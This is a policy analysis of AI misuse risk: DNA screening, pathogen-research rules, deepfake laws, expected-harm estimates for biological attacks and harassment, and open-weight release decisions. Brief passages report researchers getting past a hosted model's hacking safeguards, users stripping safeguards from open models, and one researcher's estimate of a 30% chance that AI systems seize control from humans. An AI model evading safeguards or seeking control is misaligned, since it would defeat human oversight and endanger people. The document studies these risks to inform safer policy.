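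In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA to a buyer it had not adequately vetted. The US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010, but following it was voluntary. In 2024 the government began to make research funding conditional on screening, but relied mainly on suppliers to report their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

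The White House replaced those rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with a system verified by NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified system has not approved, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

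The policy comes fully into force only in October 2027, and it does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A terrorist would probably have no federal funding either, so the policy would not cover their orders. Suppliers may decide to screen every order instead of running two systems, but the policy does not require them to.

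Other gaps concern equipment and money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries about the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have enough money for all the work it must do in a short time.

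Congress could extend the rules to every buyer. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would do this, and the House has a similar bill. Neither had become law by mid-November. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make DNA. AI companies stand to gain from better screening because it makes their models less dangerous to release, and other companies would do most of the work.

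Rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

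American rules could still have a wide effect. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the United States buys about 30% to 40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide, and foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to comply. They estimate that a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

Most screening systems compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS expects such lists to miss more AI-designed agents over time. This matters most for expert attackers, since a beginner copying a known weapon is more likely to order a sequence on the list. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, and more than 80% to screen both orders and customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa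 (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that policies should leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Better screening would not be very expensive. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and note that suppliers can get screening software for free. The £3.50 figure must depend heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is, so the low cost is the more reliable part of the argument.

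### Laboratories and outbreaks

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous in certain ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

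Funding agencies were given 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to explain how they would apply the policy. Until they do, a suspension that President Trump ordered in May 2025 remains in force. Scientists disagree about what the new rules will mean in practice. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, told *Science* that the result could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (carried by SEJ in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

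Laboratories without federal funding are only encouraged to follow the policy. Designing organisms purely on a computer, with or without AI, is still mostly allowed, although the rules apply once someone seeks federal money to build the organism. This kind of oversight is good at catching an ambitious scientist who has underestimated a risk, but it does little about people who hide their work. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas, which would not have sent a proposal to any review board.

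If every earlier defence fails, health agencies still have a chance to limit an attack. They can look for unusual illness in hospital reports or test sewage for germs. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. But reaching that judgement can take much longer, especially if the first patients seem to have flu.

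Early detection matters because outbreaks grow quickly. If cases double every three days, a health agency that notices an outbreak two weeks earlier will face about one twenty-fifth as many cases. The value of detection also depends on having vaccines, hospital beds and protective equipment ready. According to Axios, RAND counts such preparation as a form of deterrence, since an attacker has less reason to release a disease that a country can contain. This may deter a government with military aims, but it would do little to discourage someone who would be satisfied with killing a few hundred people.

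### Laws on intimate images

The main American law on intimate images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent a federal crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement covers deepfakes and copies of the reported image, according to an official notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the requirement took effect.

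A victim has to know that an image exists before she can ask for its removal, and she may never see one that circulates in a private group chat. Even prompt removal does not reach the copies people have saved. Fast removal could also help harassers, since a platform in a hurry may delete material before checking the complaint. The Chinese operators who filed thousands of false complaints against dissidents would probably find another complaint form with a short deadline useful.

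*Deepfake Nudes* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports that 48 of the 50 US states also have laws on sexual deepfakes. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it. A law on creation can apply before the image spreads, but police will struggle to find out what someone made on a home computer.

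Some governments have also moved to ban the tools. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would ban "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to add a ban on such systems to the AI Act. These bans suit single-purpose apps, but a general image editor such as Grok is harder to regulate because it has many innocent uses, and the function that changes clothing in a photograph can also remove it.

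Minnesota's ban shows how hard such laws are to draft. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, who thinks people should shun these apps and is no admirer of Musk, argued in Techdirt that xAI was probably right because the law covers far too much and conflicts with the constitutional protection of free speech. If the courts agree, the state will have to draft a new law, and people will keep using the apps in the meantime.

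All these laws concern images. Someone who receives hostile messages from fifty fake accounts has to rely on older laws against threats and stalking, and on platforms enforcing their own rules. Those laws apply whether or not the harasser used AI, but they are of little use when the harasser works for a foreign government.

### How fast each defence works

| Defence | When it acts | Time needed |
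|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | Before the customer has the material | Before the order ships |
| Laboratory oversight | Before or during the research | About 90 days for an independent review |
| Disease surveillance | After people are infected | Days to weeks |
| Platform removal | After a victim reports an image | Up to 48 hours |
| Nudify bans | Before anyone makes an image | None if the service obeys; otherwise months or years in court |
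| Criminal law | Usually after the harm | Months or years |

The law gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image, which is quick by legal standards but slow compared with the speed of an image generator. At the rate the *New York Times* estimated in January, Grok's account would have posted about 400,000 more sexualised images of women in that time, and only xAI could have stopped them at the source.

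DNA screening is the most valuable item in the table for biology because it can stop an attack before anyone falls ill. Disease surveillance may spot a problem just as quickly, but only after people are infected.

Governments also take a long time to create a defence. President Trump ordered new screening rules in May 2025. The White House issued them 15 months after his deadline, and they take full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the order. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, a pace that would produce about a dozen in 29 months.

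The Take It Down Act's removal duty began a year after the Act was signed, and the flood of images from Grok came in between. A developer should therefore count the defences that will be working on the day of release, since those a government has only announced may take effect after the harm.

### Many small steps

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each new model becomes one of the existing tools with which the next developer compares its own. A series of small increases in risk can therefore add up to a very large one, and no developer ever has to defend the total.

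Suppose that one in every 1,000 attempts at a biological attack would succeed without AI, and that developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the existing rate by no more than 10%. The first model raises the rate to 1.1 in 1,000, and the second raises it another 10%, to 1.21. Every such release passes the test, but the rate reaches 2.6 in 1,000 after ten releases, 6.7 after 20, and more than 17 after 30.

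Real releases will not all add 10%, since some add nothing and better defences can bring the rate down. But a 10% rise would be almost impossible to detect. A standard calculation suggests that Active Site would have needed more than 40,000 participants, instead of 153, to have a good chance of detecting a rise of that size in its success rate. A developer could therefore honestly report no significant increase over the previous model at every release, even if each one added 10%.

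Something like this has already begun with open models. The comparisons OpenAI and Meta used to defend their releases may both have been correct, but neither shows how much risk the whole series of releases has added since 2023.

One remedy is to also compare each release with a fixed starting point. In the example, developers might agree that the success rate must never exceed twice its level before AI. Seven increases of 10% would almost double the rate, so the eighth release would break the limit. The limit would have to apply to every developer, however. If seven companies have already published their models, the rate will still be almost double even if the eighth withholds its own.

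### When a rival goes first

Developers address this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

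Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the added risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Meta's framework of February 2025 did not need a separate clause. Its highest risk level applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would not qualify if a rival offered the same ability.

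The argument for such clauses is that withholding a model does not slow down attackers who can already download one at least as good. It only inconveniences people with good uses for the withheld model. A careful company that holds back may also lose customers to a careless one, and so lose some of its influence over how the industry behaves.

This is correct when the two models are equivalent, but that is hard to establish. Similar scores on a virology quiz do not show that two models would help a beginner equally well. The second may give clearer advice or run on a cheaper computer. The jump in uploads to Civitai after the release of Flux suggests that such differences can matter.

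A rival's model is a much stronger argument for publishing weights when the rival's own weights are already public. If the rival only hosts its model, the argument is weak, because the rival can still add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5.

These clauses also let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. Given the open models of late 2026, a company could plausibly argue that its conditions for relaxing safeguards had been met. Anthropic instead tightened its biology filter for Fable 5 that year. OpenAI's conditions would make it difficult to relax safeguards quietly, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

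A developer deciding what to do with one model has good reason to ask how much risk that model would add. A government deciding how much DNA screening to fund, or whether to limit open weights at all, needs to know the total risk, because an attacker can use every published model.

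## Estimating probability and severity

After estimating what a release would add to existing tools, an assessor has to judge how much that addition matters. A slightly higher chance of an epidemic may or may not be worse than thousands more fake nude pictures. Assessors usually compare such risks by estimating expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do.

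### Expected harm

Suppose a riverside house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost $200,000 to repair. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, although in any one year the owner loses either nothing or $200,000. If a new car park upstream raises the chance to 1.5%, the expected loss rises to $3,000 a year. Only the extra $1,000 is due to the car park, because the house already had a 1% chance of flooding without it.

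The calculation for an AI release is the same:

expected harm added = (probability with the release − probability without it) × severity

Without the subtraction, even a chess program would seem to cause hundreds of deaths a year, because there is always some chance of an epidemic. The formula also assumes that the release changes only the probability of the event. If the release could also make the event worse, as a biological design tool might, the assessor has to multiply probability by severity both with and without the release, then subtract the second result from the first.

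### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 capabilities that language models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

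In a separate scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, a drop from 1.25% rather than from 1.5%, if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Because the 0.4% forecast assumes private weights, it does not show that the risk would be that low for a model that anyone can download.

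According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team on the virology test in April 2025. Most of those surveyed had expected AI to do this after 2030.

This does not mean the risk is now 1.5% a year. After that result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put a similar question to 77 people and again got a median of 0.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one was the median for experts alone, while the new group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The new question also covered epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage, but this wider definition should have raised the figure, if anything. Forecasters may have been slow to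 react to the news, or decided that passing a written test meant less than they had thought.

The same 77 people also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5% did. The virologists expected 40%, and the superforecasters came closest with 16%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an epidemic and nine raised it. The median forecast of an epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

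Their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus only about double the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid arrest.

Bettelheim and Owens reported in September 2026 that 70% of national security experts saw a present or imminent rise in biological risk. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 25 of the 111 people surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons. The 70% is therefore about 17 people. Of those who answered, 33% thought the risk had already risen, 37% expected it to rise soon, and 12% thought a rise was unlikely ever to happen.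 The researchers recruited people through professional networks, which may have attracted those already worried about AI.

Forecasts of AI harm in general cannot replace an estimate of misuse. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts mostly expected cyber attacks and failures in critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon came lower on their list, alongside transport accidents.

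All these probabilities are hard to check. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would still be 86%, so a decade without one would hardly show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was right. The Belfer Center paper of October 2026, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, makes nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen. These are easier to check because events could prove them wrong. But they concern the form of an attack more than its likelihood, and nobody can fully test them until one has happened.

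### Building an estimate from parts

A forecaster can also break the risk into pieces and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups using a virus that could start an epidemic. The model has six parts: how many people have the money and education to try, what share could make the virus, what share would get past the police and other obstacles, what share would want to attack, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill.

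Without advanced AI, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He then supposes trials have shown that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the chance rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. No published laboratory trial has shown help on that scale.

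His estimate of 14,000 has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. It may also be too low as an average. He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, and 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000, almost twice his figure. The gap seems to arise because he reports the median of thousands of simulations, and a few terrible outcomes pull the average well above it.

The model is most useful for showing how its parts interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to attack rises, to one person in a million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. AI might raise both, but laboratory trials measure only the success rate.

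Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median went from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 8,000. This only partly confirms the model, because they had read Righetti's reasoning first and some of their ranges did not overlap.

### From all AI to one release

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% increases the annual probability by 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying this increase by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. That is a minimum for the scenario, since the survey asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

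But the 1,200 deaths are due to all AI models with the ability in question, and a developer is deciding whether to release only one of them. Suppose this release accounts for 10% of the rise, or 120 deaths a year, because attackers could get most of the same help from other models. Suppose also that another company will publish an equally capable model in six months, after which this one adds no further deaths. The release then adds 60 expected deaths.

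Most likely, nobody would die. The 60 deaths are an expected value, based on a chance of about 1 in 1,700 that the release leads to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly probability | 1.2 points | 0.1 to 1.2 points | 5 to 60 |
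| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 | 100,000 to 10 million | 60 to 6,000 |
| Share due to this release | 10% | 1% to 50% | 6 to 300 |
| Time until an equal model appears | 6 months | 1 to 24 months | 10 to 240 |

The number of deaths in an epidemic affects the estimate most, and a developer can do least to narrow it. The range in the table is the one Righetti uses. The share due to this release has the second-largest effect, and better evidence would help narrow it, such as a trial comparing the new model with the best one already available. The release adds less than a tenth of one expected death if every assumption takes its lowest value, and 120,000 expected deaths if every assumption takes its highest.

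### The same sum for harassment

Somebody is practically certain to use a popular image tool for harassment, so the assessor needs to estimate how many people this will harm. All but one of the starting values here are invented to show the method.

Suppose a new image editor with weak safeguards has 10 million users, and 0.5% of them use it over a year to make sexual images of real people without consent. If each of these 50,000 users targets two people, roughly the number of confirmed requests per abusive user that Fontana and colleagues found on X, there are 100,000 victims. If 80% of them would have suffered the same abuse through another tool, the editor adds 20,000 victims a year, or 10,000 in the six months before an equally permissive editor appears.

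| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Added victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who abuse the tool | 0.5% | 0.05% to 5% | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Victims per abuser | 2 | 1 to 5 | 5,000 to 25,000 |
| Victims who would otherwise have escaped | 20% | 2% to 50% | 1,000 to 25,000 |
| Time until an equal tool appears | 6 months | 1 to 24 months | 1,700 to 40,000 |

This result is most sensitive to the share of users who abuse the tool. A company with a hosted service can measure that share, whereas it can't measure the death toll of an epidemic that hasn't happened. It can sample requests in the first week and correct its estimate, or switch the feature off. A developer who publishes weights has to rely on figures from earlier models.

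### Greenblatt's estimate for open weights

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a much larger estimate in 2025. He thought open models good enough to help amateurs significantly in making biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if all such models stayed on company servers behind strong safeguards.

Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean an expected 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his total requires either a rise of about 0.33 points or some chance of something worse than COVID-19. He called his estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many fairly competent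 people would attempt an attack. He also worried that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings seem to.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model as a hosted service, could bring ordinary economic benefits that large. He would have opposed release on those grounds alone.

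He nevertheless concluded that release was probably better overall, because he thought it would reduce the danger of AI systems seizing control from humans by enough to outweigh the deaths from biological attacks. He put the chance of such a takeover eventually happening at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and how to control them, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

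A small benefit would be enough. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so 100,000 deaths is less than one ten-thousandth of the expected toll. If a year of open releases reduced that toll by even 0.01%, the releases would save more lives than they took. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt himself noted that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful AI faster. If that raised the danger by 0.01%, the same calculation would be a strong argument against release.

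One reader objected that safety researchers mostly worked with small open models and hardly used the largest. If so, a developer could release a small model and withhold the large one, and researchers would lose little. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit of releasing large models was uncertain, but expected it to grow as the software for working with them improved.

His advice about advocacy was more cautious than his conclusion. He would not campaign for these releases, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. He also thought that people mainly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against them, since that would mean a damaging political fight over something that probably helps their cause. He thought they should instead press companies to keep their safety promises, test honestly, remove virology from training data and support DNA screening.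 He expected to change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research or spread and sustain themselves without human help. He thought that help with designing new biological weapons would also strengthen the case against release.

This advice makes sense only for someone who shares Greenblatt's estimate of the larger danger. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, or that governments will handle the risk well, has little reason to accept the 100,000 deaths. Greenblatt accepted that the deaths would probably not be worth it if he expected future risks to be handled reasonably.

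### Invented precision

One objection is that these numbers are guesses, and that multiplying guesses makes them look scientific. The forecasters' errors and disagreements give this objection plenty of support. They were wrong by years about the virology test and by a factor of five about the laboratory trial, in opposite directions. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range even without the most extreme half.

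Some researchers describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes some of AI's possible effects on catastrophic terrorism as a "realistic possibility". This avoids false precision but can hide disagreement. Righetti cites another report that uses the same phrase for a chance of 40% to 50%, while a reader might easily take it to mean 5%. A developer who says only that a risk is "low" is also guessing, and the vague wording makes the guess harder to criticise.

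Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes doing the same for the worst AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests having one group write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Separating the two jobs may help, since a person who has just invented a vivid story is probably a poor judge of how likely it is. But a developer that underestimates the risk of a pandemic can't spread the losses over many customers or raise its prices after a bad year, as an insurer can.

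A better reason to do the calculation is that a rough answer can be enough. If a safeguard costs little and the release looks dangerous even with cautious assumptions, the developer should add it without debating the exact figure. When the answer ranges from a tenth of a death to 120,000, as in the example above, the calculation can't settle the decision, but the developer can still use it to identify which assumption to investigate first.

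### Tiny probabilities

Another problem is that extreme outcomes can dominate the sum. A one-in-a-million chance that a release would lead to the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would add 8,000 expected deaths, over 100 times the 60 in the example. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, so the answer would depend mainly on a number that no evidence supports.

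Less extreme cases can also raise the average a lot. Righetti compared several ways of estimating how many people an epidemic would kill, and most gave an average between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

Focusing on the worst cases can also draw attention away from more likely ones. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorism as similarly important to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Harassment might deserve more attention for the same reason.

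Ignoring every small probability would also be a mistake. A chance of 1 in 1,700 seems negligible for one release, but over a hundred such releases the combined chance is nearly 6%. It would be sensible to count a small probability when some evidence supports it, such as a trial or a history of attempts, and to show the total with and without the most extreme outcomes. Whoever makes the decision should at least know if it depends on those outcomes. The same rule has to apply to benefits, since a tiny chance that an open model leads to a universal vaccine could dominate the total just as easily.

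### Deaths and abuse on one scale

The two examples involved 60 expected deaths and 10,000 victims of abuse, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Health economists compare illness with death by counting lost years of healthy life. If each death takes away 40 years, 60 deaths take away 2,400. The harassment would then do more harm if victims lost more than about three months of healthy life each, on average. A loss that large seems plausible for someone who leaves her job or stops going out, but not for someone who never learns that the picture exists.

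The comparison depends heavily on the death toll. If an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average instead of 100,000, each victim of abuse would have to lose about six years of healthy life. Measuring only lost health also leaves out much of what is wrong with the abuse, including the insult to victims and the silencing of women who stop speaking in public because they have seen what happened to others.

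A developer rarely has to choose between preventing harassment and preventing biological attacks. A filter that stops an image editor from undressing people doesn't weaken a biology filter, and the company can judge each by its drawbacks and the harm it prevents. The relative weight of the two harms matters more when the filters compete for the same money or staff, or when a company has to compare two models.

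### People who never accepted the risk

Adding up gains and losses also ignores who benefits and who is harmed. The developer earns money and users get a better tool, while a person harassed with a fake picture may never have used AI. An epidemic could kill people in countries where the model isn't available. A sum treats these risks like those people take for their own benefit, such as climbing a mountain.

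Even people who work on these dangers disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how high a chance of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name one. Of the 56 people who also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, 61% put it at or above their own limit. Most respondents had worked for the US government, so their answers are weak evidence of what people elsewhere would accept.

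Requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost everything, including cars and power stations. Withholding a model can also hurt people who had no say, such as patients who would have benefited from research done with it. Societies usually deal with this by letting governments set limits on behalf of the public. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. For now, companies mostly set the limits themselves.

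The objection is stronger for harassment in one respect, because the harm is more concentrated. Sixty expected deaths among 8 billion people give each person a risk of about 1 in 130 million, whereas harassment falls mainly on women and can target one woman for months. Consent is also much more practical for images, because someone who wants to make a sexual picture of a real person can ask that person first, while nobody can ask the whole world to accept a slightly higher risk of an epidemic. A company can therefore forbid making such pictures without the person's consent, however much other users might enjoy them.

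## Weighing the benefits of openness and choosing a form of release

A rule against making sexual pictures of people without their consent takes very little away from honest users. Most restrictions take away more, because they hinder people with good reasons to use the model as well as attackers. Before choosing a form of release, a developer has to consider what people would lose under each one and how much of that a hosted model could still provide.

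### What open weights offer

Some research requires access to a model's weights, such as studying how the model works internally or testing whether its safeguards survive retraining. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists both internal study and some kinds of security research among the work that needs open models. A company can let outsiders do some of this on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. But the company then chooses the researchers and can withdraw the model during an experiment. A published model stays the same, so another team can repeat the work years later.

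Bommasani and colleagues also cite a 2023 index of how much developers disclose, on which open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones. This is weaker evidence for open weights than it looks, because companies that favor openness probably publish both their weights and their documentation, and a closed developer could publish the documentation alone.

The economic evidence comes mostly from ordinary software. Bommasani and colleagues quote a European Commission study finding that about €1 billion invested in open-source software had added €65 billion to €95 billion to the European economy. Özcan and colleagues cite the same range but concede that few studies have measured the value of open AI models. They also report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than in 2023, with many new contributors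 from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The count shows a lot of interest but doesn't measure how many projects were useful.

Open models can save money, especially for a small business that would otherwise pay per request, but the business then has to pay for hardware. Hosted models are also getting cheaper. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Competition from open models may have contributed to the cut, but so may better chips or competition from other closed models.

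Privacy is a stronger argument for openness. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, but promises to log every time an employee looks at the data and to delete almost all of it afterwards. The company is also building a system that would monitor conversations automatically while they stay on the customer's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That would give the hospital much of the privacy it wants. Open weights, however, give the same privacy to a man making sexual images of his neighbour, and the developer cannot limit it to users like the hospital.

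Open weights also leave users less dependent on a few companies and governments. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a closed developer decides for everyone which uses are acceptable, and that many products built on one model may share its faults. Events in June 2026 support their concern. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both, after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that the company could not identify them quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days in which even people who used it for unrelated work, such as translation, had no access.

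Users can reduce this dependence by keeping a second supplier, but they can't remove it while they rely on hosted models. Still, the episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, which is the main reason to host a dangerous one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could do the same work that Fable did in the report. If this is right, the government suspended Fable over an ability that was also available in a model anyone could download.

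The last benefit is defence. An open model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and those who exploit them, and Bommasani and colleagues think wide access could strengthen security overall. This argument is weaker for biology, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Biological defenders are also fairly easy to identify, so a programme for vetted users can reach many of them. Defenders against harassment include volunteer moderators and women's refuges, which might never pass such vetting. A small open model that recognises abusive messages would help them and pose little danger.

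### Release or restriction

Bommasani and colleagues make a careful case for openness. They accept that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but think governments should restrict open models only if these add to the risk from closed models and older tools such as search engines. In 2023 they found little evidence of added risk, except for sexual images. On biological weapons, they noted that much of the worrying information was on Wikipedia and that an attacker would still need a laboratory. They preferred controls on later steps toward a weapon, such as screening DNA orders. They also warned that making developers liable for what users do would hurt open developers most, because open developers have no control over their users.

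More recent advocates stress competition between countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would cede leadership in open models to other countries. An open letter on Microsoft's website (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which gave generations of American entrepreneurs a shared foundation to build on. Microsoft sells cloud computing that many customers would use to run these models.

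The competition argument has some merit for biological risk. If American companies stopped publishing models, users would download Chinese ones, which refused far fewer dangerous biology requests in Reflection AI's tests. But this only justifies publishing models no more capable than those already available, so it isn't a reason to publish the weights of Mythos 5.2.

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers rather than banning open weights, with each model as open as its developer can show to be safe. Government testing bodies would set the risk thresholds and test models against specific threats. The developer could then present a "safety case", a document that makes precise safety claims and gives evidence for each. The researchers reject a single rule for all open models, partly because some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large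 as others.

The best argument from those who favor restricting release is that a developer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by publishing it later, but cannot undo publication. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, since a model might pass a dangerous threshold before anyone had tested for it.

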